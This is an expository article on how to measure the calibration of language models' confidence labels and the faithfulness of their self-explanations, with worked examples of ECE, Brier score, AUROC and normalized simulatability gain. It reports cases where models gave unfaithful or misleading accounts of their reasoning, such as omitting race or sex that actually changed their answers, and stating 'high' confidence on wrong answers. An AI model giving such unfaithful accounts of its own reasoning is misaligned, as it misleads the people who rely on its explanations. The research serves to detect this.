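# Measuring the uncertainty of language model explanations and checking calibration across models

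## Explanations, confidence labels and the meaning of calibration

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. People now ask these models for reasons as well as answers, and often for a statement of how far to trust the result. This may be a percentage or a confidence label, which is a rough word such as high, medium or low. An explanation is any text or set of marked words that a language model gives as the reason for an answer, a prediction or a pattern in data, and a self-explanation is one that a model gives for its own answer. Weather forecasters long ago developed ways to test stated confidence against what happened, and most of their tools also work on language models. The main complication is that, unlike with a forecast of rain, it is often unclear what a confidence label on an explanation refers to.

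In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?*, van Weesep, Tedoldi and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models written records of laboratory tests from drug research. For each record, a model had to choose a category, cite its evidence and add a confidence label. Record 504631 describes a search for drugs against *Plasmodium falciparum*, the single-celled parasite that causes malaria. The prompt included the official definitions, under which "cell-based" covers only cells from a multicellular organism and "organism-based" covers any living organism, including single-celled ones. The correct category is therefore organism-based, which an expert curator also chose after reading the record. Four of the seven models chose cell-based, all with the label "high". OpenAI's GPT-4o cited as evidence that the record "explicitly indicates the use of living cells (parasites)".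 That evidence was accurate, but GPT-4o inferred the wrong category from it with high stated confidence.

For record 623968, the task was to name the physical method that detects the result. Of the six models that answered, three chose spectrophotometry (measuring how much light a sample absorbs) and three chose fluorescence. The protocol has two steps, and each group cited a different one. All six models labeled their confidence "high". If only one category can be right, at least three of those labels were attached to wrong answers. On record 623918, which involves counting bacterial colonies, the models split four to three, with six labels of "high" and one of "medium".

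The researchers selected these hard cases because the models disagreed with the database. Across the whole collection, records labelled "high" had few disagreements, so the labels carry some information. But someone who reads "confidence: high" next to a single record can't tell how much information the label carries.

One reason is that the label doesn't specify a target event, the checkable statement that a confidence refers to. On record 504631, the label could refer to the category, to the accuracy of the cited evidence, or to whether that evidence played any part in the model's choice. The choice of event can change how the same labels are judged. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that high, medium and low labels tracked how faithfully self-explanations reflected what determined the answer, but not whether the answer was correct.

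The label also doesn't specify how often the answer should be right. If "high" meant "right 95 times in 100", a few hundred cases could show it to be false. Without a stated frequency, "high" is compatible with both 70% and 99%, and no number of wrong answers strictly contradicts it.

Usually nobody has checked whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Every report included results on dozens of benchmarks, but none included this check. Until someone makes that measurement for the task at hand, a confidence label is a heuristic that may or may not correspond to being right.

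*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice medical questions, replacing the correct option in each with "insufficient information". Some of the models kept choosing one of the remaining wrong options, with high stated confidence.

### Kinds of explanation

The most familiar kind of explanation is the free-text reason, a sentence or paragraph that accompanies an answer. The evidence in the laboratory records is of this kind. Chains of reasoning steps are longer, and the model writes them before it answers, so readers tend to take them as a record of how it reached the answer, but whether they are has to be tested empirically.

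Other explanations are lists of important words from the input, such as the five words in a patient's note that mattered most to a diagnosis. A model can name the words itself, or a separate method can compute them. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for computing them, which include altering the input to see how the output changes, using gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word), and reading the network's attention weights. It also covers work on explaining the network's internal features, which are patterns of activity that respond to certain inputs. Given texts that activate a feature, a language model can write a description such as "responds to legal language". That description is a hypothesis about a pattern in data, and it can be wrong.

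The last kind is a narrative of another model's prediction. A conventional statistical model produces a score, some method estimates how much each input contributed to it, and a language model turns the numbers into a readable paragraph. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), judges including GPT-4o answered questions about predictions with different amounts of explanatory material and rated their own confidence. On questions they got wrong, mean confidence rose from 3.46 in the baseline condition to 3.90 with the full narrative. However, confidence also tracked accuracy better with the full narrative than at baseline, where higher confidence went with lower accuracy. Averaging confidence over all answers would hide both effects.

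Each of these explanations has an uncertainty, which is how likely the explanation is to be right, in whatever sense one has specified. An explanation of uncertainty, by contrast, is an account of why a model is unsure about an answer. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) presents CLUE, a fact-checking method that produces such accounts. CLUE finds passages where a claim and two pieces of evidence agree or conflict, then has the model describe how those passages bear on its uncertainty about the verdict. These accounts can also be wrong, so the researchers inserted random words into the input and checked whether the explanations mentioned a word more often when it had shifted the model's uncertainty.

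### What calibration means

Suppose a weather service gives an 80% chance of rain. A dry day does not refute it. What would count against the service is a long run of days with an 80% forecast on which it rained half the time. Calibration is this agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In symbols, let S be the stated probability and let Y be 1 if the target event happened and 0 if it did not. A scorer (anything that assigns confidences to cases) has perfect calibration if, for every value s that it states,

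P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s

In words, of the cases that get 0.8, 80% turn out true, and likewise for every other number.

*Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces an early test of this kind, a 1920 table that sorts 123 rain forecasts into bands of ten percentage points. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%. With only 15 forecasts, chance could easily explain why rain was slightly more frequent than predicted. The same problem arises whenever someone judges a rarely used confidence label from a handful of cases.

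Calibration is a property of a group of cases, not of a single case, so it is not enough to separate true cases from false ones. That requires discrimination, the ability of a score to rank true cases above false ones, whatever the score's scale. A user needs discrimination to choose which explanations to send to a human reviewer. Deciding whether a 10% chance of error is acceptable requires calibration, because the stated 10% must match the actual error rate.

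### Three measures

All three standard measures require a stated confidence pᵢ and an outcome yᵢ for each case, where yᵢ is 1 if the target event is true and 0 otherwise.

Expected calibration error (ECE) estimates the gap between confidence and accuracy. One sorts the cases into bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width. In each bin k, which holds nₖ of the N cases, one compares the average confidence cₖ with the share of true cases aₖ. The ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

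ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |aₖ − cₖ|

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts in 1950, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1 / N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Brier's original version adds up the errors for every possible outcome, so for yes-or-no events it is twice as large. Silva Filho and colleagues note that many authors now report half of it. Comparing scores across papers therefore requires knowing which version each paper uses.

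AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. The name comes from a graph that one can safely ignore. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the number as a bet: draw one correct and one incorrect case at random, and bet that the correct one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

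AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ · P(s⁺ = s⁻)

Here s⁺ is the confidence of a randomly chosen true case and s⁻ that of a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them makes a well-calibrated score miscalibrated without changing its AUROC.

The Brier score has one property that ECE lacks: it is a proper scoring rule. This means that a forecaster who wants the best expected score can do no better than to state the true probability. The proof takes one line. If the event has true probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

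q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change the second term. The first is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so any exaggeration or hedging worsens the expected score. Absolute error lacks this property. With q = 0.7, an honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a forecast of 1.0 has only 0.30, so the forecaster scores better by exaggerating. Under the Brier score, the honest forecast gets 0.21 and the exaggerated one gets 0.30.

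Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that ECE has a different loophole, because giving every case a confidence equal to the dataset's overall accuracy can push the score towards zero.

### Two scorers

To illustrate that loophole, suppose two scorers rate the same 200 explanations, of which 140 (70%) are true. Scorer A gives every explanation a score of 0.7. Scorer B gives 0.9 to 100 explanations, of which 95 are true, and 0.5 to the other 100, of which 45 are true.

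| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.7 for all 200 cases | 0.9 for 100 cases, 0.5 for 100 |
| True cases | 140 | 95 and 45 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.05 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | about 0.80 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.15 |

Scorer A has a perfect ECE because it gives every case a confidence of 0.7, which matches the observed frequency. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair of cases is tied. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

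Scorer B's confidence is five points too low in the confident group and five points too high in the doubtful group, so its ECE is 0.05. AUROC compares each of the 140 true cases with each of the 60 false ones, which makes 8,400 pairs. The true case has the higher confidence in 95 × 55 = 5,225 pairs, and 2,950 pairs are tied. Counting each tie as half gives 6,700 out of 8,400, or about 0.80. The Brier score averages 0.05 in the confident group and 0.25 in the doubtful group, which makes 0.15 overall.

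Scorer A has the better ECE, but scorer B is more useful to a reviewer who has time to check only 100 of the 200 explanations. With scorer B, the reviewer checks the 0.5 group and finds 55 of the 60 errors. Scorer A gives no basis for choosing, so the reviewer picks at random and can expect to find 30. Scorer A does correctly predict the total number of errors, which helps with planning, but it is useless for telling one case from another. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) and *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) both warn about this case and report a ranking measure alongside ECE.

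The Brier score prefers B because it takes both properties into account, and one can separate them. Group the cases by stated confidence, so that group k has confidence pₖ and a share ȳₖ of true cases. Then, as *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) sets out,

Brier = Σₖ (nₖ / N)(pₖ − ȳₖ)² + Σₖ (nₖ / N) ȳₖ(1 − ȳₖ)

The first sum is the calibration part, the error that comes from stating the wrong probabilities. The second, which statisticians call refinement, depends on how well the scorer separates true cases from false ones. It shrinks as each group comes closer to being all true or all false. Scorer A has 0 for calibration and 0.21 for refinement. Scorer B has 0.0025 and 0.1475, so almost all of its error comes from imperfect separation.

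Allan Murphy published a three-part version in 1973, which *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) restates. It writes refinement as the base-rate term ȳ(1 − ȳ) minus resolution, where ȳ is the overall share of true cases and resolution is the spread of the group frequencies around that share. The base-rate term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both scorers, while resolution is 0.0625 for scorer B and zero for scorer A.

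The split also shows how much relabelling can lower a score. According to *Proper Calibeating* (2026), refinement is the lowest Brier score one can reach while keeping the same grouping of cases. Replacing B's 0.9 and 0.5 with 0.95 and 0.45 lowers its score to 0.1475, and no further relabelling will help. Scorer A already has the lowest score its grouping allows, so improving it requires new information that separates the cases.

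Scorer B also shows a weakness in how people compute ECE, because the result depends on the binning. If all 200 of its cases go into a single bin, the average confidence is 0.7 and the accuracy is 70%. The errors in the two groups cancel, so the ECE is zero even though the scorer hasn't changed. An ECE reported without its binning scheme is therefore hard to interpret, and comparing ECEs computed with different schemes is even harder.

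### Constant confidence and base rates in practice

Some real language model outputs resemble scorer A's. In *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026), a language model made predictions about patients from tables of clinical data. Without worked examples in the prompt, its stated confidence was 0.856, whether or not the prompt included estimates of how much each variable mattered. Accuracy was 49% without those estimates and 52% with them. Adding a few worked examples raised the confidence to 0.937. Confidence did not differ between right and wrong predictions, and the AUROC was 0.50 in the condition with 49% accuracy. Unlike scorer A, the model was also poorly calibrated, with confidence about 37 points above accuracy in that condition. Replacing every 0.856 with 0.49 would close the gap but would not help a doctor pick out the wrong predictions.

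The Brier score can also mislead because it depends on the base rate. *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes that always predicting the overall share of true cases, q, gives a score of q(1 − q). This is 0.21 when 70% of cases are true but only 0.0475 when 95% are, so a Brier score of 0.05 would be excellent on the first task but slightly worse than a constant prediction on the second.

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models and one human volunteer 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the volunteer practically tied, with Brier scores of 0.103 and 0.105 (lower is better), but the model got 82.7% of the answers right and the volunteer 70.5%. If each had given their overall accuracy as the probability for every answer, the scores would have been about 0.143 and 0.208. The model's stated confidence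 improved on that baseline by 0.04, and the volunteer's by 0.10. The Brier ranking therefore hides that the volunteer was much better at telling which answers to trust on these questions, although one volunteer is weak evidence about people in general.

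## Deciding what the confidence refers to and finding the ground truth

A label of "high" confidence on an explanation can refer to at least five different claims. Suppose a model reads a patient's record and diagnoses heart disease, citing the chest pain and the heart tracing. The label could express high confidence that the patient has heart disease, that every step of the reasoning is valid, that a cardiologist would mark the same findings as reasons, that the findings support the diagnosis, or that the explanation is faithful, meaning that these findings determined the model's answer.

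Now suppose the diagnosis is right, but the model answers "no" for a second patient who differs from the first only in age, which the explanation never mentioned. The explanation is unfaithful because it left out a factor that changed the answer, even though a cardiologist might approve of every reason it gave. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* introduces the problem with a similar pair of patients and also reports real omissions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained a prediction about someone's income without mentioning race or marital status, then changed its prediction when those details changed.

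A wrong answer can also have a faithful explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding question on which Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30. An explanation that attributed the error to the parameter names would therefore be faithful.

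### Correct answers and valid steps

Correctness is usually the easiest event to check, because it only requires comparing the answer with a key, but keys contain errors. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and found 16 with a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One, on metal fatigue, depends on a conventional maximum number of load cycles. The key uses ten million, but one million is equally standard. A model that chooses one million with high confidence will look overconfident even if its reasoning is sound.

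The researchers kept 79 questions and had three models write numbered solutions to each. They labelled whether each final answer was right and, separately, marked the first false step if there was one. Of the 237 solutions, 130 had a right answer and no false step, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but a false step. The answer was right in 65% of solutions, but the whole argument was sound in only 55%. A model that gave every solution a confidence of 65% would be calibrated about its answers but ten points overconfident about its arguments.

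Step labels take much more work to produce than answer labels. Physicists had the resources to annotate only 174 of the 237 solutions. Two language models also annotated all the solutions and debated the labels. On solutions that both methods covered, they agreed on whether the answer was correct 95.6% of the time and on whether there was an error 79.3% of the time. When both identified a first false step, they chose the same one in only 51.4% of cases, compared with 15.1% expected by chance. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. Step labels are worth having because some solutions have right answers but false steps, and the lead author alone decided 16 of the 24 labels in that group.

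Annotators can agree more often on other material. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), which tests models on altered versions of familiar puzzles, three people labelled errors in reasoning steps and agreed about 91% of the time on average. *LSR-Ben* (2026) had three annotators mark the first wrong step in each solution and hired a professional annotation company for its logic problems. It also dropped solutions that annotators judged sound but that had a wrong final answer. This catches careless annotation, but it also discards good labels when the answer key is wrong.

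Language models are cheaper annotators, and giving them the answer key can help them find errors. Yeadon and colleagues tested this with eight models that checked the solutions for errors. A certified answer raised the models' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed solutions they flag and the share of sound solutions they pass, from 0.637 to 0.796. On solutions with a wrong answer, the share of errors they caught rose by 30 percentage points. There was no evidence of improvement on solutions with a right answer and a false step.

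In a follow-up with seven of the models, the researchers presented a solution's own wrong answer as the certified one, and the rate of flagging fell by 66 points. When they gave a false certified answer that contradicted a sound solution, the rate rose by 58 points, and most of the new flags marked a step in the middle of the reasoning. An automatic labeller that has the answer key can therefore appear to label steps while mostly checking the final answer.

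### Human-marked reasons and supporting evidence

For the third event, people mark the words in each input that justify the correct label. The marks don't depend on the model, so the same set can be used for many models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) used existing marks on film reviews and sentence pairs to study ten models. Each model classified a text, edited it as little as possible to change its own classification, and then classified the edited version. The researchers measured faithfulness by how often the classification changed, and agreement with people by how many edits fell on marked words.

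One version of the prompt had the model name its key reasons before editing. The edits then matched the human marks better but changed the classification less often, so the explanations were a worse guide to what drove the model's answer. Anyone who treated the human marks as ground truth for faithfulness would have preferred the prompt that produced less faithful explanations.

People also give different reasons for the same decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hate speech, where annotators with different backgrounds can disagree about both the label and the reasons for it. Expertise matters too, since a doctor may reject reasoning in a medical explanation that convinces a layperson. With several annotators, the confidence could refer to the event "matches the majority's marks" or "matches at least one person's marks".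 The second is easier to satisfy, so the same confidences will look less overconfident under it. With either definition, the marked words can also be the target for a threshold with a guaranteed error rate.

Checking whether evidence supports an answer requires a reader who has the source and knows the relevant definitions. Someone who checked only that the malaria record mentions living parasite cells would have accepted GPT-4o's evidence, although that evidence didn't support the category. Readers who check this quickly will therefore label too many explanations as supported. Even a careful check doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, because a model can cite a good passage that didn't affect its answer.

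### Why faithfulness has no answer key

Nobody can write down in advance what determined a model's answer, because models learn their own strategies in training. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that developers don't understand how models do most of what they do. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that faithfulness also depends on the particular model, so labels computed for one model can't be reused for others. A comparison of ten models therefore needs ten sets of faithfulness labels, even though one answer key is enough to grade all their answers.

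Researchers use indirect tests instead. These rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three common tests of marked words and importance scores can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. One of the three, sufficiency, is the drop in the model's probability for its answer when only the marked words remain, so a small drop is good. Another, comprehensiveness, is the drop when the marked words are deleted, so a large drop is good.

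They can conflict. Suppose a model gives the review "superb, never dull" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and one explanation marks "superb" while another marks "never".

| Marked word | Probability with only that word | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Probability without that word | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.90 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| never | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

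Suppose a model classifies the review "superb, never dull" as positive, and one explanation cites "superb" while another cites "never". "Superb" is enough for the answer by itself, but removing it leaves "never dull", which is nearly as positive. "Never" means little alone, but removing it leaves "superb, dull". Sufficiency therefore favours the first explanation and comprehensiveness the second, and neither result is wrong.

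Shanklin and colleagues argue that an explanation's purpose must determine which test to use. Their example is the notice a US lender must send when it refuses credit, which lists the principal reasons for the refusal. The legal setting justifies some choices about how to test those reasons but leaves others open. So anyone who reports that a confidence label predicts faithfulness needs to name the test and explain why it suits the intended use.

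One way to get labels is to experiment on the model directly. Karvonen and colleagues built an automated system that finds unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt and samples the model's responses again. A claim that an edit matters counts as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2. The labels come from measured outcomes, so they don't depend on the investigating model's judgement. The researchers don't treat that model's written explanations as ground truth, because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. The labels are still limited, because an edit may change several things at once, and because leaving out effects between 15 and 50 points removes the borderline cases on which a confidence estimate would be most useful.

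### Normalized simulatability gain

Another approach judges an explanation by how well it lets someone predict the model's behavior. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that says it refuses a prompt exactly when the prompt contains the word "bomb". This would be a poor rule for refusing prompts, but an accurate statement of it would be a useful explanation because it tells an outsider when the model will refuse too much or too little. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways to test whether an explanation helps with prediction. In forward simulation, an observer predicts the model's output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees the original input, output and explanation, then predicts the output for a changed input.

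*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* turns the second version into a measure called normalized simulatability gain (NSG). It works as follows:

1. The reference model, whose explanations are under test, answers a yes-or-no question about a case and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a nearby case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol level.
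3. A second model, the predictor, sees the original case, the reference model's answer and the nearby case. It predicts the reference model's answer to the nearby case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The reference model answers the nearby case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

Using existing records avoids impossible combinations, such as a woman in her thirties who reached menopause after 40. Six of the seven datasets use existing records, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income and bank marketing. The seventh, Moral Machines, consists of generated dilemmas about self-driving cars.

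Let A₀ be the predictor's accuracy without explanations and A₁ its accuracy with them. Then

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The numerator is the improvement in accuracy, and the denominator is the largest improvement possible. An NSG of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they didn't change accuracy, and a negative value means they lowered it.

For Claude Opus 4.5, predictors were 74.00% accurate without explanations and 81.38% accurate with them. This is a gain of 7.38 points out of a possible 26.00, so the explanations removed 28.38% of the predictors' errors. Across 18 reference models and 7,000 pairs of cases, NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

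The published figures average accuracy over five predictors, and results for a single predictor can be quite different. Pooled over the reference models, Qwen3-32B's accuracy as a predictor rose from 65.0% to 76.9% with explanations, an NSG of about 34%. Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of about 23%. The comparison is rough because Gemini made far fewer predictions, but explanations appear to help a better predictor less.

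The ranking of the reference models is more stable than their NSG values. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement between rankings) to 1 (complete agreement), was 0.75 across the five predictors and 0.95 across the groups of four formed by leaving out one predictor at a time. An NSG of 28% therefore means little without the list of predictors, but it is safer to conclude that one model ranks well above another.

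An average gain can hide harmful explanations. The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. Among the ten models with reported rates, between about 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, and the smallest models did worst. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It stayed on course and said it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. Results also varied by subject, with an average NSG of 42.8% on the diabetes data and 6.0% on Moral Machines. Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4% on Moral Machines, which means its explanations made the predictors worse.

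NSG describes a set of explanations, but a confidence label must refer to something that can be true or false of a single explanation. The study's finding that high, medium and low labels track faithfulness also concerns average gains within each group. One candidate event is that the predictor gets the nearby case right after reading the explanation. For Claude Opus 4.5 this happened about 81% of the time, but predictors were right 74% of the time without an explanation. A model could look well calibrated on this event by always stating its predictors' average accuracy, even if its explanations contributed nothing. Any calibration result for this event therefore has to include the predictors' accuracy without explanations.

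### Whether such tests suit self-explanations

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests don't suit language models' explanations of themselves. Many of these tests change the input and observe the output. They say this approach rests on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in 2020.

The first assumption is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. But a language model can give different answers and explanations when run twice on the same input. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. But removing a comma can change an answer, so inputs that look alike to a person may not be alike for the model. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. But models sometimes still predict a text's sentiment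 without any of the words that express it, and mangled text can trigger odd behaviour such as a refusal.

This is a strong case against tests that delete words, but a weaker one against NSG, which uses complete, realistic cases and lets two features change together. That deals with most of the third problem. The paper also explicitly leaves simulatability out of its discussion, on the ground that it is rooted in faithfulness and plausibility.

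In the main study each model answered each question once, but the researchers also ran two models repeatedly to check the effect of randomness. They calculated the NSG that a predictor would get if it always knew the model's most common answer. This was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, compared with a measured 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 34.9%. Randomness therefore explains some of the shortfall from 100%, but not most of it.

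The second problem largely remains. Three wordings of the prompt gave similar results for Qwen3-32B, with NSG between 26.3% and 29.9%, but they differed only in the role they assigned to the model. It is still an assumption that two records that differ in two features are "nearby" for the model.

A positive NSG may not show that an explanation reflects the model's own reasons, since a sensible explanation might help a predictor either way. The researchers tested this by swapping in explanations from other model families that had given the same answer. Self-explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the GPT-5 family, which had the largest difference, scored 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. Explanations from models with no access to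 the one under test therefore provided roughly nine tenths of the gain. The borrowed explanations may be right, since different models may rely on similar criteria. Still, the result is much stronger evidence that these explanations help predict the model than that they report what happened inside it.

There is also less evidence outside yes-or-no questions, and extending NSG to free text is an open problem. Karvonen and colleagues studied more varied behaviour and found that training models to explain it gave mixed results. They also gave predictors three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none improved predictions of which edits would change its behaviour.

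Herrewijnen and colleagues would also test whether people make better decisions with an explanation than without it. That is a sensible target event for a decision aid, and a trial with users can supply the ground truth. But it doesn't replace faithfulness, and they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

### Descriptions of internal features

Descriptions of a network's internal features need their own target event. Researchers often find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activity into thousands of separate patterns. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical autoencoder yields between 16,384 and 262,144 features. That is far too many for people to inspect, so language models both write and score the descriptions. No feature comes with a true description, and different scoring methods can give conflicting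 results for the same description.

Researchers can record how strongly a feature activates on each token (a word or piece of a word). These activations provide ground truth for a narrower event, that the description predicts where the feature is active. In simulation scoring, a language model reads the description and predicts the activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

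*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes several alternatives. Detection tests whether the description matches a whole passage, and fuzzing tests whether it matches particular marked tokens. Responsiveness and purity summarise similar matching judgements with other statistics. To measure clarity, researchers have a model write new texts from the description and check whether those texts activate the feature. For a feature that responds to all colours, the description "the word red" could score well on clarity but badly on detection, because it misses blue and green.

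Boggust and colleagues use a faithfulness score to test what the feature does to the model's output, which none of the previous scores shows. They strengthen the feature or switch it off, and an evaluator judges whether the description fits the text the model then writes.

When explanations are tested by predicting activation, the test data can reveal the answers without the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing results for 500 random features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public site for such features. The passages that activated a feature were mostly 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation was on the middle token. Without using the description, a rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, and a rule that only counts the marks reached 0.969. The language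 models that read the descriptions reached 0.838.

The site had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the scoring code. If the marks on the non-activating passages fell at random positions instead, the middle-token rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be statistically clear. The counting rule doesn't depend on those positions. OpenAI's older simulation data has a similar weakness because it lists the most strongly activating passages first. Predicting activity on the first five passages gives a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions.

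This doesn't prove that the language models exploited the shortcuts. In the few cases where the middle-token rule and the right answer conflicted, the models rarely followed the rule. A test with one other scoring model also didn't show that the shortcut had changed which features ranked highest. But a single score, such as a fuzzing score of 0.84, can't be read on its own as evidence for a description, because a rule can get 0.97 without using the description.

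Chen recommends reporting the best score that any rule can reach without the description. The no-explanation condition in NSG serves the same purpose. A second check is to shuffle the descriptions between features. On passages cut at random positions, one commercial scoring model reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the real descriptions and 0.013 when given shuffled ones, so its score depended on the content of the descriptions.

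### Matching the event to the use

The intended use of an explanation should decide the target event, and the event then determines which ground truth to collect.

| Intended use | Target event | Ground truth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on the answer | The answer is correct | Answer key or later outcome | Keys can be wrong or too narrow |
| Relying on the argument itself | Every step is valid | Experts mark the first false step | Expensive, and experts often disagree on the step |
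| Giving reasons that people in the field recognise | The explanation matches human-marked reasons | Marks from several suitable annotators | Valid reasons differ, and a match doesn't show faithfulness |
| Citing a source for a claim | The evidence supports the answer | A reader with the source and the definitions | Quick checks confirm only that the quotation exists |
| Auditing what drove a decision | Changing the stated factor changes the answer | Repeated runs of the same model on edited inputs | Tests can disagree, and each model needs new labels |
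| Anticipating a model's behaviour | A predictor with the explanation gets a nearby case right | The model's own answers to nearby cases | Many predictions are right without the explanation |
| Helping a person decide | The person's decision is right | A trial with and without explanations | Needs human participants, and a good result doesn't show faithfulness |
| Labelling an internal feature | The description predicts where the feature is active | Recorded activations, with shuffled descriptions as a control | Test data can reveal the answer |

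## Checking high, medium and low labels against outcomes

Once someone has chosen a target event, checking a confidence label is mostly a matter of counting. Of the explanations labelled "high", how many met the target event, and is that share larger than for "medium" and "low"? An audit takes seven steps:

1. Write down the target event and the rule for success before looking at any labels. If the output is a number, the rule has to include how close counts as right.
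2. Collect outputs from the intended use, sort them by label and sample from each group. Take every case of a rare label, and weight the labels by their real frequency when calculating overall accuracy.
3. Hide the labels from the people who grade the outputs.
4. Report the success rate for each label with a 95% interval, which is a range from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 samples out of 100.
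5. Test whether the order holds, both overall and between pairs of labels.
6. Count how often the model used each label, including any it never used, and how often it gave no readable label.
7. Repeat the audit for each model and each kind of input.

Graders can change their minds when they see a model's evidence. Van Weesep and colleagues asked an expert to classify 17 laboratory records on which most of the models had disagreed with the database. The expert agreed with the models immediately on six records, and on another six after reading the evidence the models cited. Several of these changes corrected mistakes the expert had made by overlooking the rule about single-celled organisms. But a wrong answer can also come with persuasive evidence, so it is safer for graders to record a first grade before they see the label or the model's reasoning.

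Missing labels can also distort the result. In one task in *Quality Without Usefulness*, two language models judged how large a forecast's error was likely to be. In 95 of 720 judgements they gave no readable confidence label, and none of those 95 was right. Dropping these judgements would raise the measured accuracy from 39% to 45%.

The intervals assume that the cases are independent. Counting five judgements of the same explanation as five cases makes the intervals too narrow.

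### A worked example

Suppose a model explains 300 answers, and graders who can't see the labels check whether each explanation is faithful.

| Label | Faithful | Success rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 150 of 200 | 0.75 | 0.69 to 0.80 |
| Medium | 48 of 80 | 0.60 | 0.49 to 0.70 |
| Low | 11 of 20 | 0.55 | 0.34 to 0.74 |

The Wilson interval contains every true rate that is reasonably compatible with the observed count. With k successes in n cases, p = k/n and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, its limits are

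[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For the low label, p is 0.55 and n is 20. The numerator is 0.646 ± 0.238 and the denominator is 1.192, which gives an interval of 0.34 to 0.74. The formula also gives sensible intervals at the extremes. For 20 successes out of 20, it gives 0.84 to 1, whereas the simpler textbook interval (p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) has zero width.

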